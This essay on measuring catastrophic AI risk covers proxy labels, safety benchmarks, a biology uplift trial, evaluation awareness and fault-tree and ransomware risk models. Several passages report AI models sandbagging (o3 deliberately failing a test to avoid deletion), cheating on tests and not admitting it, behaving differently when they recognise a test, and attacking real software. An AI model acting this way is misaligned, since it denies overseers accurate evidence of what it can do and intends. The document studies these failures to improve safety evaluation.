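Courts use arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups commit an offence, and police arrest 30% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other. The arrest rates would be 6% and 12%. A model trained on arrests would predict future arrests well, but it would wrongly rate the second group as twice as likely to offend. An independent measure of offending, such as a survey of victims, might reveal the mistake, but more arrest records would not.

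US hospitals, for example, used commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

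The researchers could see this because the hospital's records also contained diagnoses and test results. From the bills alone, the software would have looked fair, since it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers then trained models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 27% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses.

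Researchers have no observed AI catastrophe to check a proxy against, but they can check it against something one step closer to the harm. For example, they can compare a model's exam score with what people achieve with the model's help.

### From a test score to a catastrophe

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their AI models become more dangerous. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats these frameworks as measurement models, which use observable facts to estimate something that nobody can observe directly. A reoffending score, for example, uses a person's criminal record to estimate their risk of reoffending. Similarly, the first version of Anthropic's framework used test scores and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to sort AI models into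 safety levels.

Kasirzadeh judges a system that assigns models to risk levels by its reliability and validity. It is reliable if different evaluators would put a model at the same level, and valid if the level reflects the real danger. Evaluators can check reliability by repeating the tests, but to check validity directly they would need catastrophes to compare with the levels.

For a harm that a person commits with a model's help, at least five things must happen between the test score and the catastrophe.

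| Step | What people can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | Scores on questions and practical tasks | Abilities that the test did not bring out |
| This helps someone | Success rates with and without the model | The effect on people who would never join a trial |
| Someone tries | Suspicious requests to the company's own service | Private plans, and models running on private computers |
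| Safeguards fail | How often testers get past them | Methods that no tester has thought of |
| Damage follows | Smaller incidents | The catastrophe itself |

If the danger comes from the model itself rather than from a person misusing it, the middle steps depend on whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether anyone would notice in time.

### What safety benchmarks cover

Most published measurements cover only the model. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for known risks, using prepared triggers such as a fixed list of prompts that have fooled models before. Another 33 search for new versions of risks that researchers already understand, and only two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

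The review also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or wholly on a pass or fail rate, which doesn't measure how bad each failure is. A model that answers five rude requests out of 100 scores 95%, lower than the 99% scored by a model that explains how to make a nerve agent but refuses the other 99 requests. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for the boundaries between levels.

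A failure rate is also a poor guide to how often failures will happen in use. Suppose two companies' models each answer 5% of dangerous requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous on the first company's service and one in 10,000 on the second's, the first model will give 50 dangerous answers per million requests and the second will give five. Yu and colleagues likewise calculate that systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in risk once the analyst accounts for how common dangerous requests are.

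They call the underlying problem a proxy chain. A benchmark may use refusals as a stand-in for harmless answers, and harmless answers as a stand-in for safety, but halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. These figures show that a high score on a "safety benchmark" usually means that a model resisted a particular list of prompts. They cover benchmarks for problems ranging from offensive language to jailbreaks, so they don't show how good the best tests for catastrophic abilities are.

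### An uplift trial in a real laboratory

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with working without it. The most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran one with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety filters turned off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

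The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The final product was a virus used in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

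With so few successes, the trial couldn't have reliably detected a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

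Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more of the AI group reached the step in 21 cases. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how rare success was, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

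Götting and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialties. Someone who took o3's score as a measure of uplift might have expected novices with o3 to work like experts.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write the questions in such tests, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. Watching someone handle cells may also teach more than reading about it, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have, since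 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

Experts did not predict the results accurately either. In a companion survey, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of people would succeed without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated the success rate even for people working without AI.

The trial checks a proxy against a later step toward harm, much as Obermeyer's team checked costs against illness, and here the proxy seems to have been an overestimate. The finding applies to novices with four hours of AI training and to models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The participants also had a stocked laboratory and separate, partly simplified tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and combine all the steps.

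Later trials may have had different results. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company's biological safeguards were strict partly because it had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". Mowshowitz (2026) reprints his reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A remark in a policy argument is much weaker evidence than a published trial, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2025 result still holds.

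### Attempts, safeguards and damage

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. This is evidence that some people try, but it doesn't show how many, because a company sees only what happens on its own service and may mistake a student for an attacker. The blocked attempts also have selective labels, since no one can observe whether they would have led to harm if the company had allowed them.

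Companies can measure safeguards by paying people to attack them. Kasirzadeh points out that the result depends on the testers' skill and imagination, which real attackers may exceed, and that no team can try every possible input. Safeguards can also fail in ways that such tests don't cover. For example, a classifier, which is a program that screens for dangerous content, might resist attack well in a test but not cover the traffic it is meant to screen. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers.

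For catastrophic damage there is nothing to count, so researchers turn to smaller incidents, near misses and risk models.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence of safety

A high score on a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, unless it cheated. A low score may mean that the tester did not find the right way to ask or made too few attempts. Suppose a model completes a task on one attempt in 20. A tester who makes five attempts has a 77% chance of seeing no success, while a determined user who makes 100 attempts has a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

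A model's performance can improve after the test, even if nobody retrains it. Kasirzadeh mentions giving the model more computing time for each answer and adding scaffolding, which is software that lets it plan, use other programs and check its work. A test of the bare model may therefore understate what users can do with it a few months later.

A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 took a chemistry test and came across a note, planted by the researchers, saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but deliberately failed the test. The experiment shows that a model can get a low score when it is able to get a high one, but because the note was planted, it doesn't show how often models sandbag in ordinary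 tests.

Tests also often overstate what a model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating tried to reach the goal by unauthorised means. A model that cheats can appear to have solved a difficult problem when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. Evaluators can at least inspect a suspicious success, whereas a failure leaves no finished work to reveal a hidden ability.

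### When a model recognises the test

Tests of how a model chooses to behave may also miss harmful behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both deceive people and recognise tests could seem harmless in testing and act differently in use.

Models have been able to distinguish tests from real use for some time. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The probes separated test prompts from real ones and correctly classified existing safety tests as tests. The model therefore had information it could have used to respond differently to tests, although this doesn't show that it did.

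Newer models openly raise the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on that possibility. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's own tests. Investigators examined the model's internal activity and counted only transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic provided little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour. A model that suspects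 a test might behave better than usual, or it might take a harmful action because it assumes the victims are imaginary.

One way to measure the effect is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable models a task with a tempting shortcut. Some prompts opened with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Adding the line cut the rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is general, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could make cheating look about five times rarer than it is.

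Testing could still catch a deceptive model that recognizes 96% of tests and behaves well in them. If it misbehaves in the other 4%, 100 independent tests have a 98% chance of catching it at least once. This estimate is optimistic, because the same clue may reveal all 100 to be tests, and the model might misbehave only when given a rare opportunity that none of them offers.

Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thought it was being tested. During a test in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons this way.

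### What happens when models are no longer too weak

In October 2026 the AI testing organisation METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

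METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR's conclusions did not change while Anthropic was reviewing them.

An argument from limited capability is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model's intentions. If a model must be able to do something before it can cause a certain harm, then:

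P(harm) = P(able) × P(harm | able) ≤ P(able)

Suppose evaluators think there is a 2% chance that a model could carry out a long, covert attack. The risk from such an attack is then at most 2%, even if the model is malicious and every safeguard is useless. Now suppose its successor has a 90% chance of being able to do it. To keep the risk at 2%, the chance that the successor causes the harm, if it is able to, must be no more than about 2.2%. Developers would have to show this with evidence about the model's motives and their own safeguards, the kind of evidence METR found less convincing.

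Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not use the results to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. METR still thought the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on trends and on information from Anthropic. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability had also saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to measure further progress.

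METR had access to much more private data for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The risk could still be low if they had, since an early warning should come before the danger, but it would be harder to claim that the models are simply too weak to be dangerous.

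In addition to citing weak capabilities, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that monitoring would probably prevent much of the harm. It lists as limitations that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognize that they are being tested more often than the company believes. Test recognition was also METR's (2026) main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

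Better measurements of motives could replace the capability argument, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on such tests. This part of the case for safety therefore weakens as models improve, unless tests of motives improve at least as quickly.

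### The case for testing capabilities anyway

Capability tests can rule out a model's contribution to a harm, whereas low health spending never proved that a patient was well, because a very ill person's care can cost little. If evaluators establish that a model cannot help with any step of making a weapon, they know it cannot help someone make one, and they do not need to estimate how many attackers exist or how well the safeguards work.

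Capability tests also give results before any harm occurs, so a developer can run one before release, strengthen the safeguards and run it again. Outsiders can check whether the code worked or the samples met the standard, so this part of the chain has its own ground truth.

A test that exaggerates danger is still useful for deciding when to restrict a model. If virology questions overstate what novices can do with a model, a company that acts on the score may restrict it too early and turn away legitimate scientists. That is a real loss, but the company can lift the restriction if a laboratory trial shows it was unnecessary, whereas waiting for the trial could lead to a catastrophe that can't be undone.

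The defence works only if the tested ability is necessary for the harm. Kasirzadeh notes that attackers might combine several models that each seem safe, so a model that fails at the whole task could still contribute to an attack. Harm could also come by a route that no test covers. For example, a model that cannot help make biological weapons could still help with cyberattacks. The benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review leave many such routes uncovered.

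Within those limits, capability tests can also narrow disagreements that the absence of catastrophes cannot. Both sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's project said that tests for abilities such as self-copying could change how concerned they were, but only if they trusted that the evaluators had tried hard enough to bring those abilities out.

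## Building a catastrophe's probability from its steps

A capability test covers only the first step between an AI system and a disaster. To estimate the chance of the disaster, an analyst can build a risk model that combines estimates for every step. Engineers began doing this for nuclear power plants in the 1970s, when there were very few serious accidents to count.

### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

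An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a nuclear plant loses power from the grid once every ten years on average. It has two backup generators. If both fail, staff have a few hours to restore power before the reactor core overheats, and one time in ten they don't manage it. The tree branches at each of these points, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along the path that ends in a damaged core.

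A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. Complete loss of backup power requires generator A and generator B to fail, so an AND gate joins them. If each fails one time in 50, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 2,500. (An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient on their own.) The fault tree provides the number that the event tree needs:

0.1 per year × 1/2,500 × 1/10 = 4 in a million per year

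If one outage in 200 comes with a flood that disables both generators, the chance that both fail rises from 0.04% to about 0.54%. The yearly risk of core damage rises to about 54 in a million, more than 13 times the first estimate.

A Bayesian network makes it easier to include shared causes like the flood. Each event is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table giving the event's probability for every combination of its direct causes. Analysts can also reason from effects back to causes. If staff learn only that generator A has failed, the chance that B has failed rises from 2.5% to 22%, because A's failure makes a flood more likely.

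### A ransomware attack in ten steps

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to build models like this for the misuse of AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the harm from one type of attack into four factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It gives the full details of one, a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees. Criminal gangs of about ten people break in through a known flaw in software exposed to the internet, steal files, encrypt the company's copies and hope for a ransom of about $100,000.

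The researchers first estimate the risk without useful AI. To count the gangs, they start with about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger operators. They assume that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 40% of those attack companies this big, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt files, and that 29% of those break in this way. That leaves about ten gangs, with a range of 1 to 40. The evidence for some of these percentages is thin. One source found stolen data in 96% of ransomware cases, while another found it in only 30% of attacks that involved encryption.

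The number of attempts is also uncertain. The researchers calculated from the hours of work involved that a gang could make at most about 150 attempts a year, but past attacks suggested about 350. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

They estimated the chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of attackers' tactics. The gang must succeed at every step below. Each step's range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

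| Step | Most likely chance of success | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather files | 90% | 75–95% |
| Control the machines remotely | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the company's systems | 80% | 60–90% |
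| Get paid | 30% | 15–50% |

Multiplying the most likely values for the steps gives each attempt a 1.9% chance of success. At that rate, ten gangs making 200 attempts each would collect about 38 ransoms a year, or $3.8 million at $100,000 per ransom, not counting repairs and lost business. The chance of success would be 0.017% if every step were at the bottom of its range and 21% if every step were at the top.

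### From benchmark scores to a range of damage

Murray and colleagues then estimate how AI changes each factor. They link each one to a benchmark, either Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, which tests AI systems on 40 real software flaws. They rank the tasks by difficulty and ask cybersecurity experts how likely the gang would be to succeed at a given step if it had full use of an AI system and a particular task were the hardest that system could reliably solve. Each expert had to answer 50 such questions, five for each of the ten factors. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part.

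For each question, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons in a workshop and submit final answers separately. This procedure, the IDEA protocol, is meant to reduce overconfidence but can't eliminate it. Experts whose guesses were far from the group's average had reason to widen their ranges, and some did, but others hardly changed theirs.

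In an earlier check of the baseline figures, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. That is reassuring about estimates of how attacks work today, but much less so about predicting a gang's success from a benchmark score, because nobody has data linking the two.

To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the product is. Each run uses only one expert because someone who overestimates one factor may overestimate the others too.

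By the models' estimates, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and an AI system able to solve every benchmark task would increase it further. But human experts estimated the effect of AI only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. When the researchers tried both methods on the ransomware scenario, the human experts predicted much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

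In the remaining two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts thought AI might get in the attackers' way, but part of the fall came from the shape of their ranges. The method estimates the average of an uncertain quantity as:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the number of gangs could be anywhere from 1 to 40 and is most likely 10, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to 5–15, the average falls to 10. The expected damage drops by a quarter, although nobody has given a reason to expect fewer gangs.

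Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Their models also leave out how defenders might respond, for example by using AI themselves. The approach works best for attacks that already happen, because it multiplies a baseline number of attackers by the uplift from AI. If amateurs never attack uranium-processing plants, the baseline is zero and the estimate stays zero however large the uplift, as it would for an unprecedented catastrophe.

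### How errors multiply

Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and the estimated probability of each could be off by up to a factor of 3 in either direction. If all five estimates are too low by a factor of 3, their product is too low by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel out. The errors add on a logarithmic scale, where their combined spread grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the range for the product is a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, in each direction.

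| Number of steps | Error if all are wrong in the same direction | Error if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 243 | 12 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 32 |

If the best estimate for each of the five steps is 10%, their product is 1 in 100,000. The range around that figure is about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 8,600 if the errors in the estimates are independent, and about 1 in 24 million to 1 in 410 if they move together.

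The average also changes, because multiplying a probability by 3 raises the average more than dividing it by 3 lowers it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the factor of 3 marks a 95% range, the average probability is about twice the best estimate when errors are independent. When they move together, it is roughly 50 times the best estimate, or about 1 in 2,000. Two analysts could therefore agree on every step and still report very different risks if they disagree about how the errors are related.

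Errors in models of AI risk are probably correlated. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out that an AI system good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Most current models assume that such factors are independent, which the researchers think is rarely justified. But ten factors form 45 pairs, and estimating how each pair is related could introduce more uncertainty than it removes. Errors would also be correlated if an AI system performed below its true ability in tests, deliberately or not, because every probability that depends on its scores would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh any other uncertainty in their models.

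Ignoring such links can distort the best estimate as well as the range. For example, if half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at each of three steps 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time, the average success rate at each step is 50%. An analyst who treats the steps as independent would get 12.5% for all three. The true figure is 36.5%, because the gangs that get through the first step are mostly skilled. Experts therefore need to estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded.

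### When the calculation itself is wrong

Even a wide range assumes that the model has the right structure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for the possibility that it doesn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the calculation is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A published calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The sound case adds about 10⁻⁹ to the risk, and the flawed case adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

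A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Mistakes can also occur in the background theory, in how the model applies it, or in the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

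A flaw in the calculation could mean that the risk is lower or higher than calculated. But a calculated risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion and could rise by far more, so allowing for possible flaws tends to raise the estimate. This correction would make little difference to a calculated risk of 10%.

A calculation can still be useful after this correction. If a second, independent argument supports the same conclusion and also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The estimated risk then falls to about 2 in a billion. This would not apply to two models that use the same benchmark scores, because they are not independent.

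For AI, the correction for a flawed model can easily make up almost all of the estimated risk. Suppose the calculated chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, but there is a 20% chance that the risk model omits something essential, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then about 0.2%, or 2,000 times the calculated figure. The 1% is a guess about a situation that the analyst has failed to understand, so there is little evidence for choosing it over 0.01% or 10%. The formula shows that a very low calculated risk deserves little trust, but it can't produce a reliable estimate to use instead.

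### What happened to reactors and the Space Shuttle

According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. It estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's nuclear power plants have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, so at that rate about one core should have melted. Five have melted in three major accidents: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

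The comparison is somewhat unfair because the study examined two American plants, and the Chernobyl reactor had a very different design. In the United States, one core has melted in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If the study's estimate was right, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 22%, so the American record doesn't refute it. The worldwide record suggests that the estimate was too low by a factor of between three and five, depending on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. A single tsunami knocked out the backup power at Fukushima, much like the flood in the earlier example.

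An estimate within a factor of five is impressive for events that had hardly ever happened, but a review group concluded in 1978 that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The study's ranking of the dangers was arguably more useful than its estimate of the total risk. It had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, and the accident at Three Mile Island, two months after that withdrawal, began with a small leak that operators misunderstood.

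NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle varied far more. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The shuttles flew 135 times and NASA lost two of them, a rate of 1 in 68. The managers' figure shows how wrong confident experts can be while a record is still short, but it is a poor test of the method because it came from judgement rather than a full fault tree.

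Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA analysts used what they had learned to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. They put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for the last ones. The risk had barely improved over the first 25 flights, because NASA recognised the largest dangers only after the accidents. A risk model of something new may leave out the dangers that only an accident would reveal.

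### Why AI has no comparable failure data

A risk model of a nuclear reactor includes thousands of pumps, valves and generators. Engineers designed each for a known purpose, and many identical ones are in use elsewhere, so analysts can count how often they fail. Most of the numbers in the reactor's fault tree therefore come from events that have happened many times, even if the reactor itself has never melted down.

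An AI system has no such parts. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain that training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers at once to fit data, so developers have no blueprint showing what each piece does. They can't look up the failure rate of the part that makes a system honest, because they don't know whether such a part exists. Jackson and colleagues add that AI systems can fail in ways that hide the error, whereas a stopped pump is usually easy to detect.

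Analysts can instead split a ransomware attack into steps, as SaferAI did, since people have carried out each step many times. But the records are incomplete, because attackers and victims reveal little and what attackers do publish is mostly about successes. An analyst needs to count the failures too to estimate a success rate. For a catastrophe in which AI systems escape human control, most of the steps have no record at all.

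### Asking experts for the whole probability

Researchers can also ask people for a catastrophe's overall probability without splitting it into steps. The largest attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate on short-term questions about world events. Participants made forecasts, argued for them in teams and could revise them.

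The specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely changed either group's forecasts.

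The tournament also included short-term questions so that researchers could later compare the two groups' accuracy, and 38 of these questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters performed about equally well overall, so the result gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. However, both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025.

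For the long-term questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn rewards for predicting the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters. If everyone expects the other group to work hard at finding the truth, the best strategy is to do the same, so forecasters have a reason to think carefully about a question that nobody can settle for decades. But the score measures agreement, so if the true risk is 5% and both groups believe it is 0.5%, a forecaster who says 0.5% gets full marks and one who says 5% does badly. Adding agreed decisions to a court's data as if they were outcomes has the same weakness.

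Narayanan and Kapoor, who also doubt comparisons between AI and past disasters, object to such forecasts in general. In their view, when there is neither a relevant record nor an agreed account of how the event would happen, a probability is little more than a feeling expressed as a number. The same objection applies to a risk model whose inputs are guesses, and the simulation may make those guesses look more scientific than they are.

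In the best reply, Murray and colleagues argue that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Someone who thinks the ransomware estimate is too high can say which of the ten steps is wrong and look for evidence about it, which would be hard to do with an overall forecast of 3%. Numbers can also turn out to be wrong in a way that words like "significant" can't. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from ransomware by ten and the damage stays flat, something in the model needs to change. This reply works well for steps that people can observe, but not for the later steps of an unprecedented catastrophe, where there is still nothing to check an expert's number against.

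### Scenarios nobody listed

A risk model covers only the routes to disaster that its authors thought of. Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations of attacker, target and method in cybersecurity alone, and SaferAI modelled nine scenarios. Modellers can add a "leak" term to represent causes they have missed, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity. Splitting a step into finer parts can cause the model to miss more. An expert who estimates the overall chance that a state's hackers will get into a network may allow for methods the expert can't name, but a list of specific methods leaves those out.

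Omissions usually make the total too low. If an analyst lists nine separate routes to a catastrophe, each with a 0.1% chance, the total is about 0.9%. A tenth route with a 2% chance would more than triple it, and refining the other nine estimates wouldn't reveal the mistake. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many current models give a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can help a government decide which danger to tackle first, but it can't show that an AI system is safe enough to release.

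In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the main limitation of current risk analysis. They propose that some people write detailed catastrophe scenarios while others, acting like insurance underwriters, estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. They argue for keeping the two jobs independent and for working on several kinds of risk in parallel. Separating the jobs makes sense because people who must defend a probability may stick to respectable scenarios, and writers of a vivid story may come to believe it.

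Carpenter and colleagues also want the stories to explain what causes each event and what might have prevented it. Such detail helps an underwriter find the steps and a government see where to intervene. But each added detail makes a story more convincing and less probable, so the underwriter should also estimate the chance of the general type of event. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their process can't remove the deep uncertainty. It should find some missing scenarios, but no one can count those that remain.

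### Checking a model before the outcome arrives

An insurer can test a flood model against past floods. The experts at the 2026 workshop found no equivalent test for models of AI catastrophes, since waiting for the outcomes would defeat the models' purpose, but they identified several partial checks.

An analyst can vary one input at a time to see which errors would change the answer most, although this doesn't show whether any input is wrong. In the ransomware model, raising the chance of gathering files from 90% to its upper limit of 95% increases the overall chance of success by about 6%. Raising the chance of running malicious code from 50% to its upper limit of 90% increases it by 80%, so better evidence about that step would be far more useful.

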